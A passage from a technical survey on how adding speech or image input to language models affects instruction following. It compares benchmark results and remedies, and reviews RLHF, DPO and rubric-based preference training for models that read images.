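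The test has three parts. The first has closed questions that ask for a transcript, the speaker's emotion or gender, or a fact about the recording, with an added rule about letter case, opening or closing words, quotation marks, or the use of JSON, a format for structured data. The second has creative requests, such as a story of at least 100 words based on the recording or a description that uses the word "spicy". Programs check the answers in these two parts. The third asks for step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-4o judges whether the answers contain it. The instruction-following rate (IFrate) is the average of the three scores.

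A low score could also mean that the backbone was never good at following instructions. Lu and colleagues therefore gave each backbone the same requests with a written version of the recording, made by separate programs. It contained a transcript and the speaker's gender and emotion, such as "How are you (Gender: Male, Emotion: Happy)". The forgetting rate compares the two scores:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{IFrate}_{\text{speech model}} - \text{IFrate}_{\text{backbone}}}{\text{IFrate}_{\text{backbone}}}.$$

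SALMONN, an early speech model, scored 36.89, while its backbone, Vicuna 13B, scored 74.07. The forgetting rate is $(36.89-74.07)/74.07 = -0.502$, so SALMONN scored about half as high as its backbone.

| Speech model | Backbone | Backbone's IFrate | Speech model's IFrate | Forgetting rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LTU-AS | Vicuna 7B | 64.7 | 29.2 | −54.9% |
| SALMONN | Vicuna 13B | 74.1 | 36.9 | −50.2% |
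| BLSP-emo | Qwen-7B-Chat | 73.3 | 60.2 | −17.9% |
| DiVA | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 92.5 | 76.1 | −17.7% |
| DeSTA2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 92.5 | 89.2 | −3.6% |

DiVA and DeSTA2 have the same backbone, but DiVA lost five times as much instruction-following ability as DeSTA2, so adding speech does not have to cause a large loss. SALMONN and LTU-AS both used LoRA and still lost half or more, so LoRA did not prevent large losses in those models.

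The other two models, Qwen-Audio-Chat and Qwen2-Audio-Instruct, scored 33.0 and 47.1. They have no forgetting rate because their backbone was not trained to follow instructions. They learned this skill from speech data, and their low scores suggest that this training worked poorly.

Adding a constraint also made some models worse at the task itself. Qwen2-Audio-Instruct's accuracy at identifying the speaker's emotion fell from 67.5% with the plain question to 39.5% when the prompt added a formatting rule. Llama 3, given the written version, fell only from 86% to 83%. A speech model can therefore score well on a standard benchmark and do much worse when a user words the same question differently.

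### RLHF or instruction training in general

SALMONN and LTU-AS lost behaviour that their Vicuna backbones had learned by imitation rather than through RLHF. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned it on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared and did no reinforcement learning of their own, although ChatGPT's answers carried some indirect influence from RLHF. Models built on Llama 3 Instruct, which did have preference training, lost less. Their developers also used different methods to add speech, so the comparison does not show that preference training lasts better.

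Speech-IFEval has only one finished backbone for each speech model, so it can't separate the effects of SFT and preference training. A clean test would apply the same speech training to two versions of one backbone, one with SFT alone and one with SFT and preference training, and compare how much instruction-following ability each loses. The Tülu 3 release includes a model from each stage, which would make this experiment possible.

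In *MLAN*, Tu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B to read images, starting once from the pretrained model and once from Meta's Instruct version. Starting from the Instruct version raised the average score from 64.5 to 67.7 on language tests and from 59.1 to 61.0 on image tests. Some benefit of the earlier training survived, but Meta had trained the Instruct version on both demonstrations and preferences, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

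### Typed and spoken instructions

Speech-IFEval always gives the instruction in writing, but a voice assistant also has to recover the instruction from the audio. Chen, Yue and colleagues (2024) compared written and spoken instructions in *VoiceBench*. They took 345 IFEval prompts of fewer than 50 words, left out those that are hard to convey in speech, and made spoken versions with Google's text-to-speech software. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which a model met every constraint, averaged over strict and loose scoring.

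| System | Typed | Spoken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 73.9 | 65.4 |
| Whisper and GPT-4o | 77.7 | 73.2 |
| DiVA | 68.7 | 34.9 |
| VITA | 49.0 | 18.1 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 45.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 28.7 | 20.7 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | not available | 74.9 |

In the first two rows, Whisper, a speech recognition model, transcribes the instruction and an unchanged text model answers it. These pipelines lost 4 to 9 points with spoken instructions, mainly because of transcription errors. DiVA lost 34 points, even though its encoder also came from Whisper.

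LLaMA-Omni has the same backbone as the first pipeline, so its further training explains why it scored 28.5 points lower than the pipeline on typed instructions. It scored another 35 points lower when the instructions were spoken. GPT-4o-Audio did about as well as the GPT-4o pipeline, so at least one commercial system had largely closed this gap by 2024. Several open models also refused nearly all harmful requests in writing but far fewer in speech, although GPT-4o-Audio still refused almost all spoken ones.

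VoiceBench compares finished products with different data and designs. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (*Understanding the Modality Gap*, 2025) instead trained four backbones the same way, on about 637,000 spoken requests with written answers. They updated either the whole backbone (full tuning) or only LoRA corrections, then tested each model on five parts of VoiceBench. These are the IFEval scores. The pipeline gives the original backbone a Whisper transcript.

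| Backbone (Instruct versions) | Pipeline | Full tuning, typed | Full tuning, spoken | LoRA, typed | LoRA, spoken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.8 | 18.6 | 13.4 | 21.6 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.6 | 24.4 | 15.8 | 48.2 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.7 | 23.9 | 11.6 | 53.3 | 13.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1 | 17.9 | 13.9 | 59.2 | 21.1 |

Across all five tests, the average score fell by 8.8 points with typed input and by another 16.5 with spoken input. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the main problem is poor alignment between speech and text, rather than damage to the backbone. For instruction following, which problem is larger depends on the tuning method. After full tuning, IFEval scores with typed input were on average 42 points below the pipeline, and spoken input lowered them by only 8 more, partly because they had little room left to fall. After LoRA, scores fell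 by 18 points with typed input and by another 27 with spoken input.

Full tuning therefore damaged instruction following far more than it damaged the other abilities tested. The training data may explain this. The researchers had rewritten the requests to sound like natural conversation, and conversational answers give a model few examples of strict formats to learn from.

Longer training can narrow the gap between typed and spoken scores partly by lowering the typed score. Early in LoRA training, Qwen2.5 7B scored 62.3 on typed IFEval prompts and 14.2 on spoken ones. By the end, it scored 48.2 and 25.4. The gap roughly halved, but more than half of the narrowing came from the drop in the typed score.

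Some failures on spoken questions are simple recognition errors. One model correctly answered a typed question about the language of Brittany but talked about Britain when the question was spoken. The researchers corrected some of these errors by shifting the model's internal vectors for a few spoken words towards those for the same words in text. This method requires the text version, so it is useful for diagnosing errors but not for fixing them in voice assistants.

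### Meeting the format and answering correctly

*IFEval-Audio* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures both whether a model follows the instruction and whether its answer is right. Speech-IFEval deliberately doesn't measure the second. The IFEval-Audio benchmark has 280 recordings, mostly speech, with 40 of music or environmental sounds. Each comes with a written instruction that constrains the answer's content (such as required keywords), capitalization, symbols, lists, length or format. A judge model checks whether the answer meets the constraint and whether its meaning matches a reference answer.

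GPT-4o's audio version met 68% of the constraints, the highest score of the six systems. Gemini 2.0 Flash met 67%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 65%, Phi-4-multimodal 53% and Qwen2-Audio 30%. A pipeline with separate speech recognition met 59%, more than either open speech model. Scores were lower when the answer also had to be correct. Based on the results for each category, GPT-4o's audio version both met the constraints and answered correctly about 55% of the time, and Qwen2-Audio about 19%.

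The best system met only half of the length constraints, while three systems met over 90% of the format constraints, such as requests for JSON. Text models also have more trouble with counting than with formatting, so the weakness on length may not come from the audio. *IFEval-Audio* doesn't test the systems' text backbones, so it measures how well the systems follow instructions about audio but not how much instruction-following ability they lost when audio was added.

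### Losses after image training

Image training can also damage a backbone, but most of the evidence is about knowledge and reasoning, not exact constraints. In *Locate-then-Merge*, Yu and Ananiadou (2025) compared two backbones before and after image training. Across seven language tests, Llama 3 8B's average score fell from 62.9 to 57.1, while Mistral 7B's fell only from 56.9 to 55.4.

Other comparisons found little damage and sometimes an improvement. In *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning*, Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested versions of LLaVA, a family of models that read images. The version built on Mistral did worse than its backbone on seven of eight language tasks. The two built on Vicuna did about as well as their backbone, or better, on most tasks. The researchers suggest that stronger backbones may lose more, but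 two backbones are too few to establish this.

All three versions got worse at school mathematics and better at common-sense questions. Ratzlaff and colleagues examined common-sense questions that a model had answered correctly only after image training. For 60% of these questions, a picture could have shown the relevant knowledge. For example, a picture of a highway could help with a question about where cars travel fast. Image training may therefore have taught the models facts that also help with text.

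### Training on text that improves image tasks

Instruction training on text tasks can also help with image tasks. Tu and colleagues connected an image encoder to two pretrained Llama models and trained only the projector on image captions. They then trained the models to follow instructions, using 186,000 examples of either text tasks or image tasks. The scores below are averages over five image tests.

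| Backbone | Before instruction training | After text tasks only | After image tasks only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.6 | 47.0 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6 | 52.6 | 54.8 |

Training on text tasks alone gave the smaller model about 30% of the improvement that training on image tasks did, and the larger model almost 60%. So at least some of what a model learns about following written instructions also helps with questions about pictures.

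Part of the gain may come from better answer formatting. Before instruction training, the models answered every question "yes" or every question "no" on two of the five tests. Learning to respond properly to a question would raise those scores even if the model processed images no better. The training also used demonstrations, so the result shows that SFT on text can help with images but doesn't show whether preference training can.

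Mixing text and image data worked better than using either alone. With 75% text and 25% images, the 3B model scored 59.1 on the image tests and the 8B model scored 62.3.

### Remedies

Training on the backbone's own answers is the remedy with the best results on Speech-IFEval. Developers give the backbone a written description of a recording, save its answer, and then train the speech model to produce that answer from the recording itself. Because the backbone already writes such answers, this training should change its style little. SALMONN and LTU-AS, which learned from task-specific examples, lost 50% to 55% in instruction following, while BLSP-emo, DiVA and DeSTA2, which learned from their backbones' responses, lost 4% to 18%. The comparison isn't controlled, and the difference between DiVA and DeSTA2 shows that other parts of the recipe matter too.

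A more drastic option is to freeze the backbone's parameters. *AlignFormer* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2024) did this with a small Phi-3.1 model and used an adapter, trained only on transcription, to connect it to speech. The models were then tested on new tasks, such as translating into a given language or answering in a fixed format. When the written instruction came before the audio in training, models with an ordinary adapter followed only 15% of the new instructions on average. An adapter that produced about one vector per text token raised this to 46%. When the audio came first in training, models with that adapter followed almost 100%.

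Catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases old abilities, doesn't explain all of these losses. It is the usual explanation, and the survey *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models* (Yang, Ho and Lee, 2025) treats the gap between speech models and their backbones as a sign of it. But a model with a frozen backbone, which can't forget anything, followed only 15% of new instructions. Its adapter had probably learned to produce vectors that led to a transcript whatever the instruction was. Some of the loss that Speech-IFEval calls forgetting may have the same cause.

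In *Alignment Is All You Need*, Zhou and colleagues try to avoid this problem by leaving instructions out of training. They freeze the encoder and the backbone and train the projector to reproduce what the backbone writes in response to a caption of the recording. They report the best score among open audio models on the instruction-following part of MMAU-Pro, a broad audio benchmark.

Their theory is less convincing than this result. It states that if a recording and its caption $c$ lead to the same answers without an instruction, they will also do so with any instruction:

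$$\pi(\cdot \mid P(E(x))) = \pi(\cdot \mid c) \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(\cdot \mid P(E(x)), i) = \pi(\cdot \mid c, i).$$

This does not follow in general. If a caption mentions the speaker's accent but the backbone's answers leave it out unless the prompt asks for it, the projector could drop the accent and still match every answer in training, then fail when a user asks about it. The benchmark results support the claim, but it is still a hypothesis.

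Developers can also repair a model after training. If $\theta_0$ is the original backbone and $\theta_1$ the trained one, weight merging in its simplest form keeps only a fraction $s$ of the change:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + s\,(\theta_1 - \theta_0).$$

Reducing $\alpha$ in LoRA does the same thing, because the LoRA correction is the change. Yu and Ananiadou used a more selective version that keeps the full change for the neurons that changed most. This recovered about four fifths of the language score that Llama 3 had lost. Simple merging gave the same image score and a language score of 61.4, compared with 61.9 for the selective version.

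Distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs, can also protect a backbone during training. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, gave the backbone a transcript and a single vector describing how the speaker sounded. They trained the backbone to match the original text model's answers while it learned to recognize emotion, age, gender and accent.

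| Remedy and model | Measure | Without the remedy | With the remedy | Cost or limitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reducing LoRA's $\alpha$ from 32 to 4 (SALMONN) | Loss on Speech-IFEval | 50.2% | 8.1% | Gender recognition fell from 72.5% to 1.5% |
| Selective weight merging (Llama 3 8B with images) | Language score (backbone: 62.9) | 57.1 | 61.9 | Image score fell by 0.9 points |
| Raising the share of text data from 25% to 75% (Llama 3.1 8B with images) | Language score | 67.8 | 71.6 | Image score fell by 0.3 points |
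| Distillation (Qwen2.5 7B with speech) | Gap between spoken and typed questions | 13.3 points | 0.7 points | Depends on a transcript |

The measures differ, so the sizes of the improvements can't be compared across rows, but the methods also differed in how much they harmed other abilities. Reducing $\alpha$ restored SALMONN's instruction following but removed much of what speech training had taught it, and its transcription error rate rose from 2.6% to 11.1%. Merging and extra text data reduced performance on images very little. Extra text also reduced the compute needed for training, since a picture adds hundreds of vectors to each example. The mixture with 75% text needed about 60 million training tokens, compared with 101 million for the one with 25%.

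In Cui and colleagues' tests, a pipeline whose backbone had no further training already had a gap of only 3.6 points. Distillation therefore seems to have prevented most of the damage from teaching the model about voices and improved slightly on the pipeline.

Training on more kinds of instruction can improve compliance but also cause new damage. *ISA-Bench* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio on differently worded and formatted instructions. Compliance with format instructions rose by about 56%, but the model sometimes lost abilities and repeated a few answers similar to those in its training data. The training set was small, and a larger, more varied one might avoid this.

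### The gap in newer models

Recent tests show a much smaller gap for the best models. In *When Demonstrations Fail*, Piao, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 988 prompts from Speech-IFEval, leaving out the creative requests. They measured how often answers met the format constraint, first with the instruction alone and then with one worked example that included audio before the request.

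| Model | Instruction alone (%) | With one example (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-Audio | 40.1 | 55.7 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 60.1 | 98.6 |
| BLSP-Emo | 66.8 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 82.8 | 91.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 91.9 | 99.2 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 95.5 | 98.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 98.7 | 99.7 |

The researchers did not test the text backbones, but no backbone can score above 100%, so the gap is at most 1.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning and 4.5 points for *DeSTA2.5-Audio* (2025), the successor to DeSTA2. These constraints are fairly simple, and a harder test could still show a difference.

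Phi-4-Multimodal's jump from 60% to 99% suggests that it could already produce the required formats but often failed to do so on request. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026), a study of speech training, cites similar earlier findings that a model's scores fell sharply early in training although the ability was still recoverable. But copying a format from an example is easier than following a written rule, so the jump doesn't prove that the original skill was intact. The examples also did not make the models better at the speech tasks themselves.

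Some models are still less accurate when questions are spoken. Cui and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on spoken questions with its original backbone's accuracy on typed ones. Across six tests of knowledge and common sense, the average gap was 3.1 points for Qwen2.5-Omni and 3.5 for Kimi-Audio, compared with 28 for the older GLM-4-Voice. On mathematics, the gap was 20 points for Qwen2.5-Omni and 29 for Kimi-Audio, and even the distilled model lost 5. They limited answers to 512 tokens, which may have cut off some longer calculations.

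These tests measure correct answers rather than compliance with constraints. *TESU-LLM* (2025) provides some evidence on spoken instructions. It reports that a model trained only on written instructions did well on VoiceBench, which includes IFEval prompts. The model's encoder maps speech and text to similar vectors, so the backbone can apply what it learned from text. All of these models are small or have since been replaced, and the results don't show how large the gap is in the strongest assistants of late 2026.

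## Experiments that apply human feedback to models that read images

Researchers have also applied RLHF and DPO to models' answers about images, which tests whether these methods carry over from text. Most of these experiments aim to reduce hallucination, and several have done so. Far fewer measure instruction following, and those that do use labels from models or programs instead of people.

### LLaVA-RLHF

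*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply the three-stage pipeline to a model that reads images. The team started with LLaVA and sampled pairs of answers for 10,000 conversations about pictures. Crowdworkers chose the answer with fewer hallucinations and considered helpfulness only to break ties. The labels cost $3,000, or about 30 cents each.

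LLaVA-RLHF raters were supposed to prefer a short, accurate answer to a complete one that got the colour of a car wrong. Their preferences therefore mainly reflect accuracy, and reflect less whether the answer does what the user asked. Labelers for InstructGPT's training data had the opposite priorities.

Sun and colleagues then fitted a reward model and trained the policy with PPO. The reward model started from the SFT model and had the same difficulty matching words to pictures. In early experiments it sometimes failed to detect hallucinations, and the policy raised its reward by writing longer answers. Anthropic had handled unreliable reward models by collecting fresh comparisons, but Sun and colleagues considered this too expensive and doubted that more comparisons would fix the reward model's difficulty with images.

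Sun and colleagues gave the reward model written facts about each picture. For most pictures these were five existing captions, and for some questions they were explanations of the correct answer. The policy did not receive this text. If the policy mentioned a dog and none of the captions did, the reward model could lower the score without having to check the picture for one. Sun and colleagues also penalized length and wrong answers to questions with a known answer.

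The table shows their results for the 7B model. MMHalBench has 96 questions, and GPT-4 scores the answers from 0 to 6. On LLaVA-Bench, GPT-4 rates the general quality of answers relative to its own. MMBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

| Training | MMHalBench | LLaVA-Bench | MMBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original LLaVA data (SFT) | 1.3 | 81.0 | 38.7 |
| SFT with added human-annotated data | 1.8 | 86.3 | 52.1 |
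| The same SFT, then ordinary RLHF | 1.8 | 93.4 | 48.9 |
| The same SFT, then RLHF with added facts and penalties | 2.1 | 94.1 | 51.4 |

Ordinary RLHF raised the quality rating by 7 points without reducing hallucination, as one would expect if the judge scored the longer answers higher. Adding facts and penalties improved the MMHalBench score by 0.3, less than the 0.5 gained from better demonstrations. Because the facts and penalties were added together, the experiment can't show which helped.

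One test question asks for the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, but nobody in the picture is riding it. The original LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman, and the improved SFT model answered that the rider was a man. LLaVA-RLHF correctly replied that the picture showed only a parked motorcycle and did not give enough information, but it then discussed what gender the rider might be.

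### Corrections instead of rankings

Two long descriptions of a picture often contain different mistakes, which makes it hard to decide which is better. Even a clear preference does not show which words were wrong. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) therefore asked people to correct the mistakes directly. It collected corrections to about 1,400 answers from Muffin, a 13B model. The corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

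The corrected answer became the preferred one, and Muffin's original answer became the rejected one. The two differ only in the corrections, so a model learns little from such a pair about length or tone, which distort ordinary comparisons.

Yu and colleagues also changed DPO to give the corrected words more weight. In place of the usual log-probability of an answer, they used

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i \in \text{unchanged}} \log p_i \;+\; \gamma \sum_{i \in \text{corrected}} \log p_i\Big], \qquad N = n_{\text{unchanged}} + \gamma\, n_{\text{corrected}},$$

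where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ and $\gamma = 5$. In an answer of 60 tokens with 10 corrected ones, $N$ is $50 + 5 \times 10 = 100$. The corrected tokens then have half of the total weight instead of a sixth.

People checked each model's answers to 146 questions and requests for descriptions. The table shows the percentage of answers with each kind of hallucination.

| Training | Any kind | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
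| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muffin, before further training | 74.7 | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 |
| SFT on VQAv2, a set of questions about pictures | 65.1 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| RLHF-V with ordinary DPO | 57.5 | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| RLHF-V with weighted DPO | 55.5 | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |

The RLHF-V abstract reports a 34.8% reduction in hallucination, but this is the relative drop in object errors, from 33.6% to 21.9%. Errors of any kind fell by 26%, and supervised fine-tuning on VQAv2 alone produced half of that drop. That fine-tuning did not reduce object errors, so the drop there is due to the human corrections. The weighting changed the overall result by only two percentage points, or three answers.

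RLHF-V's result is still strong for 1,400 corrected answers and less than an hour of training on eight GPUs. In a separate comparison, 200 corrections reduced hallucination about as much as 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's rankings did. RLHF-V also reduced mistakes that come from typical associations, such as mentioning a person in any picture of a street. Across four common scenes, its object errors were on average 1.7 points more frequent within the scene than elsewhere. The gap was 5.0 points for GPT-4V, OpenAI's model for reading images.

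The training seems to have made the model less helpful in some ways. On LLaVA-Bench, its score for conversation rose from 89.3 to 93.1, but detailed description fell from 79.7 to 75.3 and complex reasoning from 97.7 to 91.6. The researchers consider the results comparable to Muffin's. A model can also avoid mistakes by describing less, and it will then do better on a test that counts only mistakes.

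### Why DPO can ignore the picture

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues described earlier, Bunny 3B did about as well on MMHalBench when its DPO training left out the pictures as when it included them. Both versions received the pictures during the test. If a model is learning to prefer accurate descriptions, the training pictures should matter a great deal. The experiment used AI feedback rather than human feedback, since its 10,000 preference pairs came from Silkie, a dataset in which GPT-4V ranked answers from 12 models.

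The reason is easier to see if we split the reward into two parts. Write $m$ for the picture, $q$ for the question and $y$ for the answer:

$$r(m,q,y) = a(q,y) + b(m,q,y).$$

Here $a$ is the answer's average reward over all pictures, so it depends on the words alone, and $b$ is what the particular picture adds or takes away. The DPO loss, which uses the policy's own log-ratios as the reward, becomes

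$$-\log \sigma\Big(\big[a(q,y_w)-a(q,y_l)\big] + \big[b(m,q,y_w)-b(m,q,y_l)\big]\Big).$$

The loss depends only on the sum, so training can lower it by changing the first bracket alone. If the preferred answers in a dataset are usually more detailed, the model can fit most of the pairs by raising $a$ for detailed answers, without using the images.

Once it has done this, further training does little to make it learn anything else. The gradient of the loss with respect to the sum has size $\sigma(-\text{sum})$, which is 0.5 at the start of training. If the words alone bring the sum to 3, the gradient falls to 0.05, a tenth of its initial size, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05.

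The problem's severity should depend on the data. In pairs where the less detailed answer is the accurate one, favouring detail increases the loss, and the model has to use the picture to tell these pairs from the others. RLHF-V's corrections remove most differences in style but leave some shortcuts. For example, if most corrections to descriptions of street scenes delete a person, a model can learn to mention fewer people on streets without using the picture.

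### An image contrast and an anchor

Wang and colleagues proposed a modified loss, called mDPO, with two extra terms. The first compares pictures instead of answers. It keeps the question and the preferred answer fixed, and pairs the original picture $m_w$ with a worse one, $m_l$, usually a random crop of less than 20% of the original:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(m_w,q,y_w) - r(m_l,q,y_w)\big) = -\log \sigma\big(b(m_w,q,y_w) - b(m_l,q,y_w)\big).$$

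Both sides have the same question and answer, so $a(q,y_w)$ cancels. Training can lower this term only by making the answer's probability depend more on the picture.

The second term, the anchor, counters DPO's tendency to make preferred answers less probable by encouraging a positive reward for them. It is $-\log\sigma(r(m_w,q,y_w) - \delta)$, with $\delta$ set to zero. In the earlier example, with $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss was 0.31 whether the log-ratios were 6 and $-4$ or $-2$ and $-12$. The anchor adds 0.44 in the first case and 0.80 in the second, so training now favours the first, which keeps the preferred answer probable.

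| Model and training | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench answers with hallucinations | Object HalBench descriptions with invented objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bunny 3B, no preference training | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| Bunny 3B, DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| Bunny 3B, mDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |
| LLaVA 7B, no preference training | 2.19 | 57% | 54.7% |
| LLaVA 7B, DPO | 2.14 | 65% | 49.0% |
| LLaVA 7B, mDPO | 2.39 | 54% | 35.7% |

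Ordinary DPO helped Bunny slightly and made LLaVA hallucinate more often on MMHalBench. mDPO improved both models on both tests. When experts compared Bunny's answers after each kind of training, they preferred mDPO's answer or found no difference 89% of the time.

Both terms were necessary for the full gain. Adding only the anchor to DPO raised Bunny's score from 2.28 to 2.36, and adding only the image contrast raised it to 2.50. Adding both raised it to 2.96, which is more than the sum of the separate gains. The choice of the worse picture mattered less, since replacing the crop with an unrelated picture still gave 2.81. More data helped mDPO but not DPO, which is consistent with DPO learning something other than how to use the pictures.

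About half of Bunny's gain over DPO came from one of the test's eight categories, questions with a false premise (such as asking about an object that isn't in the picture), where its score rose from 1.50 to 4.17. On questions about the attributes of objects, Bunny did worse after mDPO (3.08) than before any preference training (3.92). With only 12 questions per category, the individual scores are unreliable, but the pattern suggests that the model mostly learned to check whether the question matched the picture. On AMBER, another hallucination test, the share of a picture's objects that Bunny mentioned also fell, from 75.6% to 67.4%.

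It is unclear whether newer and larger models have the same problem. *Same Semantics, Different Paths* (2026), a study of models that read text from images, calls imbalance between words and pictures a central challenge in preference training, but it cites Wang and colleagues' result for this rather than repeating their experiment. The experiment would be simple to repeat, since it only requires running the same training again with the pictures removed.

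### Apple's comparison of data and algorithms

LLaVA-RLHF, RLHF-V and mDPO used different models, data and algorithms, so their results are hard to compare. In the Apple study *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024) changed one of these at a time. They trained LLaVA 1.6 7B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three datasets. LLaVA 1.6 7B is considerably better than the LLaVA models in the earlier experiments.

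| Source of the 5,000 pairs | MMHalBench | LLaVA-Bench | Share of objects mentioned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 2.75 | 80.9 | 68.1% |
| RLHF-V: people corrected answers | 3.35 | 72.1 | 64.7% |
| Silkie's data: GPT-4V ranked answers | 3.00 | 83.1 | 68.0% |
| POVID: GPT-4V inserted errors into good answers | 2.93 | 81.9 | 71.8% |

The human corrections reduced hallucination by far the most, but they also lowered the LLaVA-Bench score by almost 9 points. The researchers use LLaVA-Bench partly to measure how well a model follows instructions and how complete its answers are. On this evidence, human feedback that targets false statements can make an assistant more accurate but less useful.

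The stored answers may have caused much of that loss. Other models had written them, and some were shorter or plainer than LLaVA 1.6's own. Amirloo and colleagues also trained on RLHF-V's pictures and prompts with new answers. LLaVA 1.6 wrote these answers during training, and a 34B version of LLaVA compared them. The MMHalBench score was almost the same as with all of RLHF-V's stored answers (3.27 and 3.26), but the LLaVA-Bench score was 79.7 instead of 70.6. Both the answers and the source of the labels changed, so the experiment does not show which change raised the score.

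The MMHalBench scores in this table come from a revised version of the test. In the original, GPT-4 judged each answer against a reference answer and a short list of objects, without access to the picture. Amirloo and colleagues found that it sometimes marked correct details as hallucinations because the reference left them out, so they used GPT-4o and gave it the pictures. The RLHF-V researchers also found GPT-4 unreliable on this test and used human judges instead. Sun and colleagues, however, report that GPT-4 agreed with people in 94% of cases for two early models. The main scores for LLaVA-RLHF and mDPO rely on the original judge, so small differences between those scores mean little.

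As in the text experiments, the data mattered more than the algorithm, and reinforcement learning with PPO had no clear advantage over DPO. PPO with POVID's prompts and a reward model trained on Silkie's data scored 3.09 on MMHalBench and 80.2 on LLaVA-Bench, while DPO on the full POVID dataset scored 3.07 and 78.1. PPO training collapsed when the reward model was trained on POVID instead.

A better model may also learn preferences that have little to do with the picture. When Amirloo and colleagues trained a model on all 80,000 of Silkie's pairs, its score on LLaVA-Bench, where a judge rates the answers, rose from 80.9 to 90.6. But its accuracy on POPE, a basic test of whether a model can tell if particular objects are in a picture, fell from 86.4% to 81.8%. The drop could have other causes, and the researchers did not try training without the pictures.

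However, they found a way to make the model rely more on the picture without using preference labels. They hid about 99% of the vectors that represent a picture and had the model rewrite parts of a good answer, mostly from the words alone. DPO then used the results as rejected answers. This raised POPE accuracy to 88.8% and the LLaVA-Bench score to 86.3, but the MMHalBench score stayed at about 2.7. Generating new rejected answers during training raised the MMHalBench score to 2.99.

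### From human raters to rubrics

Developers continued to collect human preferences about pictures, and one later collection, MM-RLHF (2025), also led to a reward model. But human labels are expensive, and *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards AI feedback to reduce the cost. In the paper's own method, strong models write a rubric for each picture and question, with essential criteria for a correct answer and additional criteria for useful detail.

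The researchers then sampled 32 answers to each question from Qwen3-VL-30B, a much more capable model than LLaVA or Bunny. A judge model scored every answer three times on each criterion, and the researchers kept the median score. A preferred answer had to meet nearly all the essential criteria in full, while a rejected one had to fail at least one or only partly meet two. They trained on the resulting pairs with DPO.

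On three tests with diagrams, charts and science problems, this raised the average score from 81.1 to 82.7. Choosing pairs by outcome alone, without a rubric, lowered it to 75.8, even though the model had again written all the answers itself. A likely reason is that a model can misread a chart and still reach the correct final answer, and DPO then rewards the misreading along with the answer. The training questions came from the same three datasets as the test questions, so the gain may be smaller on other datasets.

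*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* reports one result relevant to instruction following. Qwen3-VL tended to write long, heavily formatted answers, and telling it to be concise lowered its average score on the researchers' own broad benchmark from 59.5 to 52.4. After training on concise answers chosen with rubrics, it scored 61.0 under the same instruction. Asking for short answers no longer reduced accuracy, but the researchers don't report how often the answers were actually short.

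### Tests of instruction following with pictures

Neither LLaVA-RLHF nor RLHF-V tested exact constraints such as a word limit or a required format. Two benchmarks now test such constraints in requests about pictures. MIA-Bench gives a model a picture and a request with several layers of constraints. MM-IFEval has one part with constraints on the text of the answer and another with questions that depend on details of the picture.

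Xiao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *MM-IFEval-Pro*, tested the effect of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They built 13,547 training prompts in Chinese and English, with an average of three constraints each. They kept a prompt only if a model answered it correctly, which removed contradictory combinations of constraints. They then trained two 8B models with GRPO, using the share of constraints met as the reward.

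| Test | Qwen3-VL 8B, before and after | InternVL3.5 8B, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MM-IFEval-Pro (their own benchmark) | 78.7, 89.3 | 64.6, 87.6 |
| MIA-Bench | 84.9, 86.5 | 82.1, 84.6 |
| MM-IFEval, constraints on the text | 61.3, 65.0 | 51.6, 55.9 |
| MM-IFEval, questions about the picture | 51, 52 | 34, 33 |
| IFEval (text only) | 83.9, 86.7 | 72.6, 78.9 |

The gains were largest on the researchers' own benchmark, which they had built with the same process as the training prompts. Gains on the independent tests were much smaller, but scores rose on all the tests of written constraints. Scores on questions about the picture hardly changed for either model, even though training on some prompts also rewarded finding the right object or reading the right number from a chart. Both models' average scores on nine general image benchmarks stayed within half a point of their starting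 values.

This matches the pattern in text models, where reinforcement learning with program checks mainly teaches models to meet the requirements that the programs check. A program can count the sentences in a photo caption without the photo. The IFEval gains also suggest that much of what the models learned was unrelated to images.

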